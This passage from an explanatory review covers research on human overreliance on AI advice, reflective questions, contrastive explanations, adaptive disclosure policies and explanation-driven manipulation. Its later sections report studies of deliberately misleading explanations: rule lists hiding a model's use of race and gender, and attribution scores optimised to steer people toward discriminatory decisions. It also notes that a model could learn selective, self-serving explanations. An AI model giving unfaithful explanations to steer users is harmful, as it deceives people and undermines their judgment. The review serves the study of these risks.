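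In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the only significant difference in overreliance was that people asked to look for assumptions overrelied less than people asked what-if questions (*p* = 0.008). The gap was probably about 15 to 19 percentage points, judging from the size of the test statistic. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but what-if questions may instead have increased it, or each may have had a small effect.

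The test also treated the three flawed tasks as if different people had done them, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. A further analysis of accuracy that accounted for repeated answers by the same person still found a difference between the assumption and what-if groups.

The adjusted accuracy figures in that analysis are in the opposite order from the main results, with the assumption group worst at 33% and the what-if group best at 58%. Taken literally, they contradict the paper's conclusion.

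The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted wrong answers as right and right answers as wrong. The analysis also makes the flawed drafts look easier to judge than the sound ones, the opposite of the main results. If the coding was reversed, correcting it puts the four groups' adjusted accuracy in the same order as in the main results, as the last row of the table shows. Even then, it is unclear whether assumption questions led to higher accuracy than no questions, because the paper reports both *p* = 0.002 and *p* = 0.33 for that comparison.

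Reversing the coding would also make sense of a finding about personality. The published analysis links actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own opinions, with lower accuracy. With the coding reversed, open-minded people were more accurate, as research on considering the opposite would suggest. Need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking, had no clear effect under either coding, so the willingness to be proved wrong may matter more here.

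#### What participants thought of the questions

The paper's summary says users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumption questions, but their ratings did not differ significantly. Participants rated the two sets of questions combined as most helpful. The combination did not significantly reduce overreliance, and people found it more mentally demanding than the assumption questions alone. So the mismatch between what people liked and what worked concerns the combination.

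Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people who tried the assumption questions, the what-if questions and no questions. Six preferred the assumption questions, four preferred the what-if questions and one preferred no questions. Seven thought the assumption questions best supported critical thinking, and five thought the what-if questions did.

The interviews show how the questions could help. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant went back to one step and noticed that the AI had assumed information that wasn't in the source. Both kinds of question sent people back to the plan and the source material, including some who had barely looked at them before.

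Several participants found the what-if questions useful but tiring. One called them "more mental work than I expected". The researchers had intended participants to trace the consequences of changing a step, but many just used the question as a reason to check whether the plan made sense.

#### Why assumption questions may have done better

The researchers suggest that people can find an assumption by looking at a single step, but have to imagine a change and follow it through the rest of the plan to answer a what-if question. This explanation is plausible, but the two prompts also differed in other ways.

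The assumption questions came with possible answers that the AI had tailored to each step. For a notice about new library services, one option was that members are more likely to read a notice that begins with a clear, appealing summary. Such options gave participants something definite to agree or disagree with. The what-if questions used the same template for every task and left participants to write their own answers. Part of the assumption questions' advantage could therefore have come from the AI-written options.

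The what-if questions also narrowed people's attention to one step. Participants had to choose the most critical step, which was not necessarily the flawed one. In the app task, someone might reasonably choose the step of identifying frequent complaints and praise. They could describe what would go wrong without it and never look at the instruction to emphasize the positives. People who answered assumption questions usually examined several steps, although they had to examine only one.

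A better what-if question for this task would have been "What if most of the reviews were negative?", which tests the plan in a case where it would fail. But a system would have to detect a possible flaw before it could generate that question.

### Explanations that name an alternative

Contrastive explanations save people from having to think up an alternative themselves. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, argue that ordinary explanations often miss what the user wants to know. Suppose an AI recommends exercise A to someone who wants to build muscle. An ordinary explanation lists everything in A's favor, including the person's fitness, equipment and preference for exercising indoors. A user who was considering exercise B learns little from this if B also suits them and their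 equipment. A contrastive explanation would be that both exercises are suitable, but A builds muscle more effectively.

The system has to guess which alternative the user has in mind. One model chooses the recommendation, and a second predicts what an average person would choose. The system then finds the relevant differences between the two choices, and a language model puts them into words. Users therefore don't have to give their own answer first.

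An experiment with 628 people compared having no AI, ordinary explanations and three kinds of contrastive explanation. The alternative in the contrastive explanations was the predicted choice, a random choice or the choice the participant had already made.

Participants who saw the predicted alternative improved their skill at the task significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions were no less accurate. They also learned somewhat more than participants who saw a random alternative, but the difference was only marginally significant. Using the participant's actual first choice instead of a predicted one produced no clear gain in learning or accuracy, and participants felt less competent and less in control when they had to answer first.

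The content of the explanation evidently mattered, since the groups with ordinary or contrastive explanations all received AI recommendations with reasons. The result is notable because Gajos and Mamykina had earlier found no learning when people saw a recommendation and an explanation together. Buçinca and colleagues tested only short-term learning.

Contrastive explanations don't necessarily reduce overreliance. They point out the user's likely mistake, which helps when the AI is right. But Miller's objection that they support only the AI's choice applies here too. When the AI is wrong, they could lead the user to abandon a correct first idea.

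An explanation against the AI's recommendation avoids this problem. It can come from a second model, because two equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2024) tested this on deceptive hotel reviews, the same kind of task as the hotel guest's. When people saw the second model's opposing explanation, they relied less on the first model's predictions, and their overall accuracy did not fall.

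Here, too, the alternative comes with extra information, namely that the models disagree. If two equally accurate models disagree about whether a review is fake, exactly one of them is wrong, so the first model is wrong in half of these cases on average. If that model is normally right 80% of the time, its risk of error rises from 20% to 50% when the two disagree. A guest could therefore benefit just from knowing about the disagreement, without reading either explanation. If both models make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to show.

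*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons against the AI's answer, and showed them only to users who reported high trust. In almost all settings, the counter-explanations reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. They also reduced total inappropriate reliance, so any rise in underreliance was smaller than the drop in overreliance. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasons themselves from the effect of showing them only when users reported high trust.

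### Does the benefit come from the question or the information?

Most of these designs change several things at once. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023) came closest to isolating the effect of asking a question. Its 204 participants judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some received an AI explanation, and others received the same kind of information phrased as a question.

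Participants were better at spotting flawed statements when they were given questions than when they were given explanations or no help. An invented example is the statement "A tourist stole my bicycle, so tourists are thieves." An explanation would be that the argument generalizes from a single case. A question would be, "If one tourist steals a bicycle, does it follow that tourists are thieves?"

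The result shows that questions can help people use good information, but the AI in this experiment was always correct, so the experiment didn't test whether questions also protect people from bad information. A leading question from an AI that is wrong could make someone doubt a sound argument.

The questions also pointed people directly to the flaw. In the example above, a person only needs to ask whether the conclusion follows. The what-if template in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment gave no such hint and produced no clear benefit. The what-if console didn't help either; it gave people plenty of information, but about the model instead of the case. On this evidence, questions and counterfactuals don't help much on their own. People seem to do better when something directs them to a fact or a step in the argument that they can judge for themselves.

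In 2025, Fischer and colleagues published a taxonomy of questions for reflecting on machine-assisted decisions, based on the Socratic method of teaching by asking questions. The questions can be about assumptions, evidence, other viewpoints or consequences, among other things. In these terms, Ghosh and colleagues compared a question about assumptions with one about consequences. The taxonomy gives designers a useful list of options, but it doesn't establish which types of question reduce overreliance.

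The right type of question probably depends on where the error lies. For Nadia, "What does the AI assume about the number of loans an applicant may have?" would be a better question than "What if Ahmed had one loan fewer?", provided she knows the current regulation.

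## Can a system learn when to show and when to hide?

Most of the designs so far treat every case alike. For example, they delay every recommendation or shorten every explanation, although this can help in one case and do harm in another. In adaptive disclosure, the system decides what to show in each case.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, base the decision on how often people go wrong with and without a piece of information:

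value of information = error rate without it − error rate with it

Suppose loan officers misjudge 40% of one type of application on their own and 25% when they see the AI's recommendation. The recommendation lowers their error rate by 15 percentage points, so the system should show it. For another type, they misjudge 10% alone and 20% with the recommendation, so the system should hide it. If showing information has drawbacks, the system should show it where it reduces errors most.

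Giacchetta and colleagues proved that no policy can do better than this one if the system knows the true values. In practice, the system has to estimate them, because nobody can decide the same case afresh both with and without the information. They also proved that a policy based on estimates can do worse than never showing the information, but the most it can lose shrinks as the estimates improve.

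### Earlier systems that chose when to advise

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the risk that defendants released before trial would break the terms of their release. In the adaptive version, participants first gave their own estimate, and a model trained on 6,250 earlier human estimates then determined whether they would see an algorithm's estimate. They saw it for 37% of defendants.

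Participants who used the adaptive version scored 0.622, where 1 would mean their estimates exactly matched what happened. The score was 0.578 both for people who always saw the algorithm's estimate after giving their own and for people who saw it at random times. The algorithm alone scored about 0.60. On a second measure, which penalizes large errors more heavily, participants who used the adaptive version still did better than those who always saw the algorithm's estimate, but the algorithm alone did better than both groups.

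Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, also estimated how likely each participant was to be right. Their 289 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The system turned each participant's first 20 answers into a set of rules, which the participant could correct. To estimate the participant's chance of being right on a new case, it then applied these rules to similar cases with known answers.

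One version of the system hid the AI's recommendation but kept the explanation when it estimated that the participant was more likely than the AI to be right. Participants with this version were right 75.4% of the time, compared with 72.0% for those who always saw the recommendation and the AI's confidence, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078). Two versions that always showed the recommendation did about as well. One displayed the estimated chances that the participant and the AI were right (75.8%), and the other asked participants to answer first whenever they were more likely than the AI to be right (76.7%). Comparing the participant's chance of being right with the AI's may therefore have mattered more than hiding the recommendation.

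A system can also learn about a new user as it goes along, but adapting can help only if different cases call for different help. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested such a system with 80 people, who found out after every answer whether they had been right. In one task, participants identified animals in pictures, and the researchers had arranged for the AI and a panel of human experts to fail on different animals. Choosing the source of help case by case worked better than every fixed design. In the other task, participants answered exam-style questions, and the adaptive system did no better than always showing a language model's answer.

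### Choosing among four kinds of help

These systems were designed to improve the decision at hand. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, published in August 2026, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues also tried to improve what people could later do without help.

Participants read about a fictional person and chose which of two sets of exercises suited that person better. An expert in exercise science had decided the right answers. The sets differed in one important respect, such as whether they served the person's goal. A simulated AI recommended a set and explained its choice with a fact about one of the exercises. When the recommendation was wrong, the fact was true but irrelevant. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, for example, the AI might recommend running over yoga because running would let the person exercise at maximum intensity.

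Buçinca and colleagues described the task as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent a series of choices. At each step the system is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to a new state. In this model, what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

The state combined five facts:

- whether the participant scored low or high on need for cognition
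- which of four concepts decided the question: exercise intensity, the person's goal, a medical condition or safety
- whether the AI's recommendation was right or wrong
- whether the participant had answered more or less than 60% of earlier questions on that concept correctly
- whether the participant had done well or badly on three unaided questions at the start

With four possible concepts and two possibilities for each of the other facts, there were 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states.

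In each state, the system could take one of four actions:

- *no help*
- *explanation only*, without saying which set the AI recommended
- *recommendation with explanation*
- *help on demand*, which showed the recommendation and explanation only if the participant clicked for them

The reward combined two goals:

*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*

Here *p* is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they later answer an unaided question on the same concept correctly. Both are 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much learning counts, from 0 (only the current decision matters) to 1 (only learning matters).

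### How Q-learning finds a policy

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Q-learning finds one by keeping a table with a value for every combination of state and action, in this case 64 × 4 = 256 entries. Each entry, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The method goes through recorded decisions one at a time and adjusts the relevant entry:

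new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × (best *Q* in the next state) − old *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The bracket contains the difference between the entry's current value and the value estimated from the new evidence. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward that estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count.

Suppose a participant sees only an explanation, answers the question wrongly, and later gets an unaided question on the same concept right. So *p* = 0 and *d* = 1. The policy for learning uses λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, which makes the reward 1. With invented values of 4.0 for the old entry, 4.0 for the best entry in the next state and 0.1 for α, the update is:

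4.0 + 0.1 × [1 + 0.99 × 4.0 − 4.0] = 4.096

The entry rises, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to choose explanations alone in that state. The policy for accuracy uses λ = 0 and γ = 0, so the same event earns a reward of 0 and future rewards don't count. If the old entry were 0.60, an invented value, it would fall to 0.60 + 0.1 × [0 − 0.60] = 0.54. Since γ is 0, each entry in this table is roughly the share of answers people got right with that kind of help in that state.

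After many passes through the data, the policy picks the action with the highest value in each state. This version of the method is called offline because it learns from past decisions and doesn't experiment on people while they use the system. Researchers can therefore inspect a policy before anyone relies on it. They can also credit an action for a later test result, since the records already contain it.

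The records came from 142 online workers. Each answered 33 questions, 24 of them in two blocks where the system randomly assigned a type of help to each concept. The AI was right 75% of the time. Unaided questions before, between and after the blocks measured what participants had learned. The two blocks produced about 3,400 decisions for the 256 entries, or 13 per entry on average, so some estimates were probably rough.

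### What the policies chose

When the AI was right, the accuracy policies mostly showed the recommendation with its explanation. When the AI was wrong, they mostly gave high scorers no help, and gave low scorers either no help or help on demand.

Help on demand can protect people from a wrong recommendation because, for those who rarely ask, an optional recommendation is nearly the same as a hidden one. Buçinca and colleagues found that low scorers clicked for help only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for high scorers.

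The accuracy policies reduced overreliance by removing incorrect advice rather than by trying to make people think harder about it.

The learning policies differed more between the two groups. For low scorers they favored explanations alone, while for high scorers a recommendation with an explanation worked well too. Whether the AI was right made no difference to these policies, probably because even its misplaced explanations stated true facts about exercise.

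The low click rate suggests that some users seldom ask for help, so they may not be the best judges of when they need it. In two user studies, Giacchetta and colleagues compared letting people choose when to see information with letting a learned policy choose. Teams could do better with the policy, but the advantage varied between tasks. People also seemed to follow advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it.

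### Did the policies help?

Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on new participants, giving each person the version that matched their score, low or high. In the first experiment, one group always saw a recommendation with an explanation, a second had the accuracy policy and a third had the learning policy. The second experiment added three groups: one with explanations only, one with randomly chosen help, and one with a combined policy that gave accuracy and learning equal weight.

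| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 316 | 964 |
| Questions on which help was possible | 21 | 15 |
| Unaided questions afterward | 6 | 9 |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy policy compared with fixed support | Better for low and high scorers | Better for low and high scorers |
| Group that beat the AI alone | High scorers, with 75% | Low scorers, with 77% |
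| Learning policy compared with always showing both recommendation and explanation | No clear difference in learning | No clear difference in learning |

The accuracy policy improved decisions in both experiments. In the second, it also did better than randomly chosen help, so variety alone doesn't explain its success. In the first experiment, people who scored high on the trait were right only 59% of the time without help, but with the policy they did better than either they or the AI did alone. In the second, low scorers did so instead. Because the group differed between experiments, the results give little reason to think that the trait determines who will outperform the AI with the policy's help.

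Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, low scorers with the learning policy did better on the later unaided questions than low scorers with the accuracy policy (*p* = 0.02), but no better than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. The accuracy policy may therefore have hindered learning, since people who receive no help also miss the facts in the explanations.

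Even that difference disappeared in the second experiment. Buçinca and colleagues think this was partly because they had cut the number of questions with possible help from 21 to 15, which left fewer chances to learn. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that, compared with always showing both, the learning policy changed learning by 0.19 standard deviations for low scorers (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.54) and by −0.18 for high scorers (−0.48 to 0.11). Given these intervals, the policy could have modestly helped or harmed either group.

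The combined policy was about as accurate as the accuracy policy, and people learned about as much with it as with the learning policy. The similarity in learning is not strong evidence for the combined policy, because none of the six groups in the second experiment clearly differed from the others in learning.

### Learning more and overrelying more

If overreliance is a sign that people haven't thought about an AI's advice, and learning is a sign that they have, people who learn more should overrely less.

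In the first experiment, the two were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.008). Participants also overrelied more when they saw an explanation alone than when they saw it with a recommendation. This comparison was exploratory, and the policies had determined what each participant saw, so the second experiment tested it properly by giving one group explanations alone throughout.

Low scorers in that group learned more than low scorers who always saw both, but they also overrelied more. High scorers did not show this pattern.

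One explanation is that low scorers did think about the explanations and were misled by them. Someone who reads that running allows maximum intensity, and thinks about it, learns something true about running but may then choose it for a character who wants to become more flexible. An explanation without a recommendation might also seem like neutral background information, which people have less reason to question. This would fit Pham and colleagues' hypothesis-cue account.

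If so, asking people to study the explanation more closely would not protect them. They would need a prompt to look again at the case, such as a reminder of the person's goal.

The evidence for extra learning is weaker than it looks. The reported *p* = 0.04 appears to come from a test with two degrees of freedom, but a comparison of two groups has only one. With the method the paper's other learning tests seem to use, the *p* value would be about 0.075. The increase in overreliance, also reported at *p* = 0.04, doesn't have this problem.

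The measure of overreliance was also unusual. Participants who saw only an explanation had no stated recommendation to accept, so Buçinca and colleagues counted every wrong answer on questions where the AI was wrong and participants had received some kind of help. Some of these answers would have been people's own mistakes, but such mistakes should have been about equally common in both groups, so they probably don't explain the difference. Buçinca and colleagues add that participants may have taken a favorable fact about one exercise as a recommendation anyway.

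Given this result, we can't safely infer from overreliance that someone didn't think, or assume that a design that helps people learn will also help them reject bad advice. But the result doesn't prove that thinking harder causes overreliance.

### When the system has to guess

Buçinca and colleagues gave the policies information on whether the AI was right on each question, an advantage no deployed system would have. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep other factors from confounding the results.

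The policy that supported the participants had information about whether the AI's recommendation was wrong. The AI that scored 71.4% or 73.3% alone did not. With only two options, it could have used that information to switch every wrong recommendation and always be right. The experiments therefore show that hiding wrong advice at the right moment helps people, but not that people would beat the AI with a policy that has to estimate when the advice is wrong.

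A real system can make two kinds of mistake. It can classify a bad recommendation as reliable and show the misleading advice and explanation, or classify a good recommendation as unreliable and withhold it.

An invented example shows how much these mistakes matter. An AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. People are right 60% of the time on their own, 85% when they see a right recommendation and 30% when they see a wrong one. The table compares a system that always shows its recommendation with three that hide the ones they doubt:

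| | Always show | Perfect estimate | Good estimate | Weak estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations hidden (of 20) | 0 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Right recommendations hidden (of 80) | 0 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 80 | 75 | 72 |

If the system identifies wrong recommendations perfectly, adaptive disclosure adds six correct decisions. If it flags 80% of the wrong recommendations but also 20% of the right ones, it adds only about one. The weak estimate still catches most of the errors, but it hides so much good advice that decisions are worse than if the system showed everything.

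The same numbers show how doubtful a recommendation has to be before hiding it pays. Let *h* be a person's accuracy alone, *g* their accuracy with a right recommendation and *w* their accuracy with a wrong one. Hiding improves the decision on average when

chance that the AI is wrong > (*g* − *h*) ÷ (*g* − *w*)

In the example this is 25 ÷ 55, or about 45%. But in a task with two options, an AI that estimated its answer was more than 50% likely to be wrong would switch to the other answer. So a system that relied only on its own confidence should hide a recommendation only when it estimates a 45% to 50% chance of being wrong, which may be rare. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, even the AI's low-confidence recommendations were right 60% of the time.

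Hiding advice can help in more cases when the person is good at the task. For someone who is right 75% of the time alone, 90% with a right recommendation and 40% with a wrong one, the threshold falls to 15 ÷ 50, or 30%. This supports estimating the person's chances of being right as well as the AI's, as Ma and colleagues did. Their estimates of people's accuracy were only moderately good, with a correlation of 0.48 with actual accuracy.

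Ma and colleagues also found that withholding good advice can hurt performance. Sometimes their system estimated that the participant was more likely to be right than the AI, but the AI's recommendation was correct. In these cases, participants whose version of the system hid the recommendation did worse than those whose version showed it. Ordinary measures of reliance can miss this effect because participants can't reject a recommendation they never saw.

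Noti and Chen's learned policy, which worked without access to the outcomes, made the right choice about showing advice 74% of the time. To measure how much this lack of access mattered, they gave another group of participants a policy that used the actual outcome of every case to show the algorithm's estimate only when it was closer to the truth than the participant's. On the first of the two scores, the learned policy achieved about 60% of this second policy's improvement over always showing advice. On the score that penalizes large errors more, it achieved only 20%. A realistic policy can still help, but probably by much less than one with access to the outcomes.

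People may also react to the withholding itself. In the group that saw advice at random times, those who happened to receive less of it followed it more readily. This helps if the advice a system shows is nearly always right, but it makes any wrong advice it does show more harmful.

Some other facts in the state would also be hard to obtain. To track how well a person is doing on a concept, the system needs quick feedback on their earlier decisions, which is rare outside the laboratory.

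Need for cognition is easier to measure but may not be the best guide to who needs protection from overreliance. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), each person's rate of overreliance was stable throughout the study but only marginally correlated with the trait. The researchers suggest adapting the system to people's behavior as they use it. This again requires finding out which accepted recommendations were wrong.

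### Learning what to write

A system can also learn what to put in an explanation. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether short texts were written by a human or an AI. The explanations listed features to look for but gave no recommendation. With explanations from leading language models, people were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

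Shu and colleagues used more than 21,000 of these decisions to train a model that predicts how readers will respond to a text and its explanation. They then trained a language model to write explanations, giving it a higher reward when the first model predicted that readers were more likely to answer correctly. In a new experiment, people who saw these explanations were right 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points more than the comparison groups, one of which saw only the text.

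This method needs the right answers during training but not when someone uses the system, so it avoids the unrealistic advantage in the exercise study. But language models are good at this task on their own, and a model rewarded when readers answer correctly may learn to mention only the features that point to its conclusion. The explanation could then work much like a recommendation and mislead readers in the same way when the model is wrong.

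## When does selective disclosure become manipulation?

Shu and colleagues rewarded a language model for explanations that led readers to the right answer. With a different reward, the same method could lead readers to whatever answer the designer preferred. A designer who only decides which words to gray out can also steer readers this way, to a lesser degree.

### Pitfalls and dark patterns

Ehsan and Riedl classify harmful explanations by the designer's intention. A dark pattern is a design meant to trick people into doing something, without regard for their interests. The harm in an explainability pitfall, such as the misplaced faith in the number-reciting robot, is unintended.

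A company that knew people take numbers as a sign of intelligence could display invented ones to win customers' trust. Users might be unable to tell its screen from the researchers'. According to Ehsan and Riedl, a pitfall becomes a dark pattern when someone creates it on purpose.

They add that good intentions don't excuse designers, who should look for pitfalls in advance. This is difficult because a pitfall usually appears only when people use an explanation and react in unexpected ways. The same design can also change category. If a company learns from its own tests that an explanation makes people rely too heavily on the AI, and keeps it because sales have risen, the company can no longer call the harm unintended.

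Ordinary explanations can have this kind of side effect. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, with or without an explanation of which features had mattered. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly linked to people less often giving up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But it was also linked to more trust in the AI's competence and a greater tendency to hold the AI responsible, both of which were linked to more of these mistakes. The researchers measured trust and responsibility but did not vary them, so the causal chain is less certain than the correlations.

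### Evidence that chosen explanations can mislead

An explanation can influence people even when it has almost no content. For the nutrition study mentioned earlier, *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) built a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

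When asked whether they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, people who saw no explanations gave a median answer of 3 out of 5, those who saw empty explanations gave 4, and those who saw real ones gave 5. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

With groups of ten, these differences could be due to chance, and Eiband and colleagues only describe them. One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised "the best result" to anyone who followed the recommendation, which the group without explanations never read. The four people who chose salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that unsupported promise.

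#### Leaving out the damaging part

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied explanations that look accurate by the usual standard, fidelity. Fidelity is the share of cases in which a simplified explanation gives the same answer as the model it describes.

Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Most students wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates, and wrote three explanations of it as lists of rules. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

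| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the gap is very large. It appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

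An explanation can closely match a model without mentioning race because other facts, such as a ZIP code, can stand in for it. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Suppose a lender rejects everyone born abroad, and these are exactly the applicants in its records with less than ten years of credit history. The explanation "we reject applicants with less than ten years of credit history" would match every past decision and still hide the real rule. An interactive counterfactual could expose the rule if someone thought to change only the applicant's place of birth.

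The procedure is uncomfortably similar to Lai and colleagues' well-meant filter, which also based explanations on what people considered relevant, although it left the other words readable.

#### Adjusting the explanation to the reader

Li and Yin (2024) automated the steering in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI gave a recommendation and a score for how much each feature or word had contributed to it.

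From the decisions of 272 people, Li and Yin trained a model to predict how a person would respond to a given case, recommendation and set of scores. It predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task. They then searched for new scores *e*′ that would

minimize the gap between *H*(*x*, *y*, *e*′) and the target decision, while keeping the sum of *e*′ on the same side as *y*

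Here *x* is the case, *y* is the AI's recommendation and *H* is the predicted human decision. The condition on the sum keeps the scores consistent with the recommendation, which stays the same throughout. The search doesn't need access to the AI.

In one version, the altered scores were meant to steer people toward discriminatory judgments, such as that men are high earners and women are low earners, or that Black defendants will reoffend and white defendants won't. In three of the four tasks, people who saw these scores made significantly less fair decisions than people who saw standard explanations, on at least one of two measures of how error rates differed between groups. In the toxicity task, the difference was only marginally significant.

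In another version, the target was the best available estimate of the right answer, which combined independent human judgments with the AI's recommendation. Accuracy rose significantly in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the altered scores about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones, whether the changes were meant to harm or to help. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice the manipulation. The ratings are indirect evidence for this, since each person saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with.

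The helpful version raises the harder ethical question, because a false account of the AI's reasons led people to make better decisions. The search started from random numbers and changed them only according to their predicted effect on the reader, so the resulting scores were not reliable evidence of how the AI had reached its recommendation.

#### Good advice with a bad reason

Misleading explanations can also undermine correct advice. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students in AI a simulated version of ChatGPT and 19 logic puzzles. The system answered 13 puzzles correctly, seven with a sound explanation and six with a misleading one. When asked which word in a list didn't belong, it correctly picked "flowers", but said the other words were colors, when they were all names of flowers.

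Students did significantly worse on the puzzles where correct advice came with a misleading explanation, and the drop was largest among weaker students. Students' confidence was not clearly lower. But the two kinds of explanation accompanied different puzzles, so some of the gap in performance may come from differences in difficulty. The cause is also unclear. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that bad explanations made students distrust good advice, but also that students were satisfied with the explanations and didn't check the advice. But satisfied students should have accepted the advice and been right, since the advice was correct.

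People don't always fall for a bad explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. A designer therefore can't count on an explanation working as intended, whether the aim is to mislead people or to help them.

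### Objections to well-meant concealment

Every explanation leaves something out, so omission alone can't be manipulation. One useful test is whether a design would still work if users knew what the designer had hidden and why. Nadia, the loan officer, could learn that her reflection card leaves out minor defects and keep using it. Someone who learned that Li and Yin's helpful scores began as random numbers would have little reason to look at them again.

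A design can pass this test and still be paternalistic, limiting people's choices for their own good without their agreement. Nadia is an experienced professional who has to answer for her decisions. If the bank hides half of an explanation to make her think, it treats her like a student who has to show her work, though she never agreed to be taught.

The bank has a reasonable answer, because the friction mainly protects Ahmed, the customer whose loan is at stake. Employers often impose checks on their staff for the sake of other people, as hospitals do with checklists. This answer does not apply to the hotel guest, who personally bears the consequences of a bad booking and might prefer to take the risk. The bank's answer also depends on the concealment working. In de Jong and colleagues' experiments, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers less than full ones did, and withholding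 information for people's own good is hard to justify if they would do better with it.

Concealment can also deprive people of the grounds to contest a decision. In the bail experiment, leaving out race and gender removed the strongest reason to object to the model. The person who loses most may never see the explanation at all. If Nadia's explanation omits the outdated loan limit, Ahmed unknowingly loses his best argument.

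Designers also can't be sure what counts as a distraction. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, the pricing formula distracted people who were judging apartments but let the researchers see where the model would fail. Asking users what they consider relevant doesn't settle the matter, because a person can want a feature kept out of a decision and still need to know that the model used it. The law students needed to see race because they thought it should play no part in bail decisions.

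### Would the replies weaken the friction?

Defenders of seamful design can reply that user agency is one of its stated aims. Ehsan and Riedl list agency alongside configurability, which lets people adjust a system to their needs, and the later procedure for choosing seams has contestability as a goal.

This aim distinguishes seamful design from deception but does not safeguard against it, and agency can work against friction. People who can configure an explanation can also switch off whatever slows them down. Those who dislike effortful thought would presumably do so first, though they may be among the people the friction was meant for. A designer who overrides their choice keeps the friction but reduces their agency.

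A second possibility is to hide detail but provide it on request. This answers much of the objection about contesting decisions, and a little evidence supports the approach. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students query the bail model in different ways, including by race and gender. Only one of the six was willing to trust the model, close to the share among students who saw the actual rules. But all six had already taken the survey about which facts a model should use, so they had a good idea of what to ask. Nadia has had no similar prompt to ask about the loan limit.

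The effect on friction depends on what is behind the link. If it is a distraction, no friction is lost. If it is half of a solution, the user only has to click instead of working out the missing part. People who never click still face the friction, but their right to see the rest makes no practical difference to them. There may be many such people, since those low in need for cognition rarely asked for optional help in Buçinca and colleagues' exercise study.

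Telling users that something is missing is the only reply that could increase the friction. With a specific message, such as "two steps of this route are hidden", people would notice the gap. A vaguer one, such as "this explanation is incomplete", might only make them suspicious of every recommendation, including the right ones.

Timing probably matters as well. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the warnings that helped came while the chatbot was steering the user, and a briefing beforehand had no significant effect. A single notice when Nadia first logs in may therefore do little. In a shopping experiment they cite, "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the influence of promoted products. Both experiments concern slanted advice, so a notice about a partial explanation might work differently.

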